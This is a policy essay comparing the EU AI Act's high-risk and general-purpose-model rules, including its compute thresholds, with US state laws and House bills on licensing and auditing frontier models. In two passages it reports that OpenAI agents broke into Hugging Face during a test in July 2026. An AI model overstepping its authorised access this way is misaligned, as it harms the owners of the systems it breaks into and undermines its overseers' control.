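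Both sides may be right about different companies. MacCarthy and Propp's examples of Europe's weakness are cloud computing and large language models, where a newcomer needs enormous amounts of money, chips and electricity. The high-risk rules can't have been an important cause of Europe's weakness in these areas, since they apply mainly to particular uses of AI and had not taken effect when the article appeared. The prospect of them may still have put off some investors. MacCarthy and Propp say almost nothing about companies that build applications, but the omnibus mostly helps those companies, for which a fixed compliance cost matters much more.

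The case for industrial policy is weaker than the case against relying on deregulation. MacCarthy and Propp assert that subsidies and energy access are the effective part of the American approach, but they offer no comparison to support this. American companies dominated cloud computing long before the recent subsidies for chips and data centres. A local-content rule might protect European manufacturers, but it would not by itself give Europe a competitive language model, and it could raise costs for companies that have to buy local parts. Bradford's list of obstacles seems the more convincing part of their argument.

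### What applies now, and who is ready

The postponement left several duties in place. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to disclose chatbots and label deepfakes. Older systems had extra time, until 2 December, to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. The new bans on sexual imagery took effect that same day.

Most of the standards for high-risk systems are still missing. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Without one, the Ohio company has to work out on its own what counts as "sufficiently representative" training data, without knowing whether a regulator will agree. European Parliament Research records that the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, and that the first, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The rest were still in development. The new start dates are fixed, so the duties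 will begin on schedule even if the standards aren't ready, unless lawmakers postpone the duties again.

MacCarthy and Propp worried in 2021 about how national authorities would work together, but five years later some member states had also been slow to name theirs. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission which body would serve as their single contact point, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark still had not named its national supervisor on 6 August, which left Danes without a national route for complaints.

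The Commission is further along. Since August it has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when those powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The amending law promises the AI Office "adequate resources" and leaves the amount to be decided in the ordinary budget.

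The Office faced a test almost at once when, in July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Uuk reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Three advocacy groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to go further and build the capacity to verify AI companies' claims about their computing power and test results.

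## General-purpose models and what the United States should borrow

In April 2021 MacCarthy and Propp predicted that the United States would not copy the AI Act's comprehensive structure. The Obama and Trump administrations had left AI to individual agencies, and MacCarthy and Propp expected the Biden administration to do much the same, perhaps with more attention to risk. They therefore looked for smaller ways for the United States and the EU to cooperate.

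One was self-certification, in which American companies would declare that they met the EU's high-risk criteria and the US government would police those declarations. MacCarthy and Propp compared this with Privacy Shield, under which companies had promised to follow EU-style privacy rules when they moved Europeans' data to the United States. The Ohio company would mainly have gained a regulator at home, because the Act already lets it check its own hiring program. Privacy Shield was an awkward model because the EU's top court had struck it down nine months earlier. The court objected to American surveillance, not to self-certification, but its ruling made clear that such a scheme depends on European judges trusting American oversight.

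They also suggested that each side could recognise the other's conformity assessments. That might help medical device makers, who need an outside assessor. Their most modest suggestion was that regulators in finance, consumer protection and employment compare methods with their European counterparts, and perhaps later recognise each other's work in selected areas. This was also the easiest to arrange, because the agencies already existed.

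The EU and the United States set up the Trade and Technology Council that the Commission had proposed. It met from 2021 to 2024 and produced a joint roadmap on AI risk, but no self-certification scheme or mutual recognition of AI assessments.

### What the states did

Congress has passed no general AI law since 2021, so the prediction has held at the federal level. Among the states, Colorado came closest to the EU's approach. Its 2024 law used the term "high-risk", divided duties between developers and deployers, and covered decisions such as hiring and lending. But it did not require a conformity assessment before sale, and it concentrated on discrimination, where MacCarthy and Propp had found the EU's draft weakest. The governor signed it with reservations, and in 2025 the legislature postponed its start to 30 June 2026 to allow time for changes.

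California, New York and Illinois then passed laws about the most capable models, known as frontier models. According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, large developers in California must publish a plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. These laws resemble the EU's chapter on general-purpose models much more than its high-risk rules. MacCarthy and Propp could not have foreseen this from the 2021 draft, which did not include that chapter.

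### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The chapter requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. If the Ohio company builds its CV program on an OpenAI model, it can use OpenAI's information in its own conformity assessment. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

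A provider whose model poses systemic risk must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the large-scale risks it finds. It must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

Under Article 51, a model belongs in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications a computer performs on decimal numbers.

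A common estimate of that number is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. To process each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

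A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. One with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens needs about 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the threshold. These are roughly the sizes of two models that Meta released in 2024. The smaller model would exceed the threshold if trained on about 24 trillion tokens. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only the active parameters count in the formula.

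A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission may accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It bases this decision on the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's performance on benchmarks, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and its number of business and individual users. The Commission can change the threshold as technology improves.

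### The objection to compute thresholds

In July 2026 Beier and MacCarthy wrote that the AI Act and parts of the Biden administration's executive order on AI had created arbitrary thresholds "based purely on computing power metrics rather than actual risks". This is MacCarthy's only known criticism of the EU's rules for general-purpose models, and he and Beier do not develop it beyond that sentence.

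"Purely" is wrong as a description of the EU law. Computing power creates a presumption that the provider can contest, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The threshold also has no role in the high-risk rules, which depend on what a system is for.

The Biden order fits the description better, since it required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But it set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because its drafters thought such models were more dangerous for their size. Both thresholds were provisional, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

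A narrower version of the objection is much stronger. Three of the seven criteria in Annex XIII themselves measure size: parameters, training data and computation. "High-impact capabilities" also differ from risk, since a very capable model with good safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one without them. Nobody has shown that models become dangerous at 10²⁵ operations rather than at 10²⁴ or 10²⁶. As training methods improve, developers can get the same capabilities from less computation, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the models it was meant to cover.

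Still, a developer can estimate computation before training starts but can't measure risk properly until there is a model to test. Regulators can use the threshold to decide which models to examine. Beier and MacCarthy would need a similar test too, because regulators have to choose which models to audit before they audit them.

### The proposal to Congress

Beier and MacCarthy want a government body to license every frontier model. To get a licence, a developer would have to pass an audit by an approved, independent organisation. A neutral technical agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write the standards, with advice from industry, academics and civil society groups. Serious breaches would carry criminal as well as civil penalties.

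This is stricter than the EU law. The provider of a general-purpose model in Europe notifies the Commission and can then release the model without waiting for approval. The Act does not require an outside audit, although the Commission's voluntary code of practice provides for independent evaluators in many cases. The Act caps fines for these providers at the same level as fines for most other breaches, and it creates no criminal offenses.

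To keep the licensing body from delaying releases, Beier and MacCarthy would treat an audit as approved if a set time passed after its submission. They take the idea from the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the US merger review law, which requires companies planning a large merger to notify the authorities and then wait, usually for 30 days. When that period ends, though, the authorities have not approved the merger and can still sue to undo it. Beier and MacCarthy do not say whether the government could withdraw a licence it had granted by missing a deadline. This matters because the licensing body could easily be short of staff, as the EU's AI Office was when its powers began.

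The audits would at first cover only "material" risks, which are large or hard to reverse. Beier and MacCarthy name three:

- **Cybersecurity:** automated cyberwarfare, disruption of critical infrastructure and large data breaches.
- **Biology:** new viruses and help with designing biological weapons.
- **Loss of control:** harmful action by an AI system without meaningful human oversight or a way to intervene.

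The EU's code of practice covers these too, along with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and the large-scale manipulation of people. The Act's definition of systemic risk is broader still and includes harm to fundamental rights. The shorter list would be easier to audit, but it would leave out discrimination. Beier and MacCarthy would preserve the state consumer protection laws that might cover some of it.

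The third risk is a surprising choice for MacCarthy, who in 2023 dismissed conscious, independent AI systems as science fiction. The two positions are compatible, because a system can do harm unsupervised without being conscious. But he now treats this risk as a priority for legislation, although it is close to one he had thought didn't deserve public money.

Beier and MacCarthy would also drop the distinction between developers and deployers and place the duties on whoever provides the model to the public. They call the distinction a loophole, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do both jobs and could shift responsibility from one role to the other. The EU keeps the distinction but avoids much of this problem, because a company that does both jobs has both sets of duties. The distinction is also useful, because a law with no duties for deployers would not cover decisions that affect applicants,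 such as how much weight the supermarket chain tells its managers to give the CV program's rankings.

The wording also leaves out models that a company runs only inside its own laboratory, since the company does not provide them to the public. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test, so a law that applied only on public release might not have covered them. The EU law has a similar weakness because it generally excludes testing before a product reaches the market.

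Beier and MacCarthy also want Congress to limit the president's use of export controls. They complain that the administration used these controls as a "kill switch" against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, through letters that bypassed the law. They argue that without limits, an administration could ignore the new system whenever it liked. The AI Act has no direct counterpart, since it leaves national security to the member states.

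Finally, they propose narrow preemption. Federal law would displace state law on biological weapons and cybersecurity risks, but states would keep their powers over consumer protection, privacy and liability for harm. Loss of control is on the list of material risks but not among the preempted subjects. A developer could therefore face one federal audit for biological risk and several sets of state rules for loss of control. The AI Act, by contrast, limits what member states can add on any subject it covers.

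### A consensus on audits, not licences

Beier and MacCarthy describe audits and licensing together as an "emerging consensus". Their main evidence is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. But according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the draft would license the auditors, not the models. A government centre would approve independent verification organisations, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire one. A developer would publish a report by the time it released a new model, but would not need permission to release it.

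The state laws offer no more support for licences. IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies independent audits as the main difference between the Illinois bill and the California and New York laws. So even the audit requirement, which Beier and MacCarthy call a rapidly emerging state standard, came from a single state. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that the Illinois audits start only in 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois law, but that does not mean they would accept a licence for each model.

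On 22 July, a week before Beier and MacCarthy's article appeared, Obernolte's office completed the text of a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan again among the sponsors. Beier and MacCarthy do not mention the bill, though it addresses some of their concerns. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill describes annual audits for large developers and continuous assessment of very large ones by licensed organisations. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

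The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. This process would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. It would provide much of what Beier and MacCarthy want, but an administration might still be able to use export controls by citing another reason, such as foreign policy.

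They want auditors to apply common standards from an agency like NIST. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would instead have each organisation that assesses the very large developers propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for a licence, subject to minimum requirements. This would let methods change quickly, but two organisations could reach different conclusions about similar models.

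Developers would also pay for their own annual audits, but they and their auditors could not hold a financial interest in each other. Beier and MacCarthy recommend learning from accounting, where auditors have sometimes been too lenient with the clients who pay them.

### Defining "frontier" without computing power

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that disagreements over definitions and scope have often blocked legislation. Beier and MacCarthy leave the most important definition open. They want to license "all frontier AI models" but offer no test for which models qualify, while the laws and bills they praise use computing power as a test.

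| Law or bill | Training operations | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Provider can contest; Commission can designate models below the line |
| California law | 10²⁶ | Heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York law | 10²⁶ | Main duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | 10²⁶ | Developer's revenue above $50 million; audits above $500 million |
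| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10²⁶ | Annual audits if revenue exceeds $50 million and AI spending reaches $1 billion over three years |

Illinois followed the California and New York laws closely, so its definition is probably similar. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft that Beier and MacCarthy say "correctly identifies" the need for audits, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning.

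The American threshold is ten times higher than the EU's. The 405-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation would trigger the EU's heaviest duties for general-purpose models but none under the FRONTIER Act. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model that falls below the EU's threshold, while the definitions in the American bills offer no way to do this. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, even though more efficient training would normally be a reason to lower it. If Beier and MacCarthy's objection applies to the EU, it applies at least as strongly to these bills.

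The bills' revenue and spending criteria don't solve the problem, because they measure the size of the company. They spare small firms the cost of an audit, but a small firm could still build a dangerous model. A law could instead require short capability tests of any model that might be dangerous, followed by a full audit of those that scored high. Legislators would still need a rule for deciding which models must take the short tests, and it is hard to find a substitute for computing power as the criterion.

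Beier and MacCarthy's idea of material risk could help at the next stage, in deciding what the auditor looks for. They want risks that can be "clearly articulated and measured", but they don't set numerical thresholds. The bills are more precise. The FRONTIER Act, for example, counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars in damage.

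### Chinese models

That summer MacCarthy applied similar ideas to foreign models in *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security. On 16 July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, a model that scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost much less than its American rivals. Eleven days later Moonshot published the model's weights, the parameters that let anyone run and modify it. US officials accused the company of training Kimi K3 on the output of an Anthropic model, which Moonshot denied. The officials also discussed ways to restrict Chinese models.

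MacCarthy wanted the government to test all sufficiently capable models, American or Chinese, for the same three risks. Those that passed could enter the US market, and the government could withdraw a model if later tests revealed a flaw. He noted that NIST had already done a preliminary analysis of Kimi K3, so testing Chinese models was feasible. He thought a neutral international agency would ideally do the testing, and he suggested inviting China to help create it.

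The proposal comes closer to the EU's approach than anything in his article with Beier. It makes market access depend on meeting safety requirements, wherever the developer is based, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems. The EU's duties for general-purpose models also apply to Moonshot if it offers Kimi K3 in the EU, although they do not include a government test before release. Withdrawal would work poorly for a model with public weights because people who had already downloaded it could keep running it, so safety would depend almost entirely on the test before release.

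### Where federal legislation stands

The two House bills differ on preemption. The Great American AI Act would, for three years, displace state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, but not those on how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. That is closer to the targeted approach Beier and MacCarthy recommend, but its sponsors aim it at the California, New York and Illinois laws, including the Illinois audits that Beier and MacCarthy praise.

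Congress has enacted neither. In September the FRONTIER Act was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development than before, but thought the process might not be quick. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.
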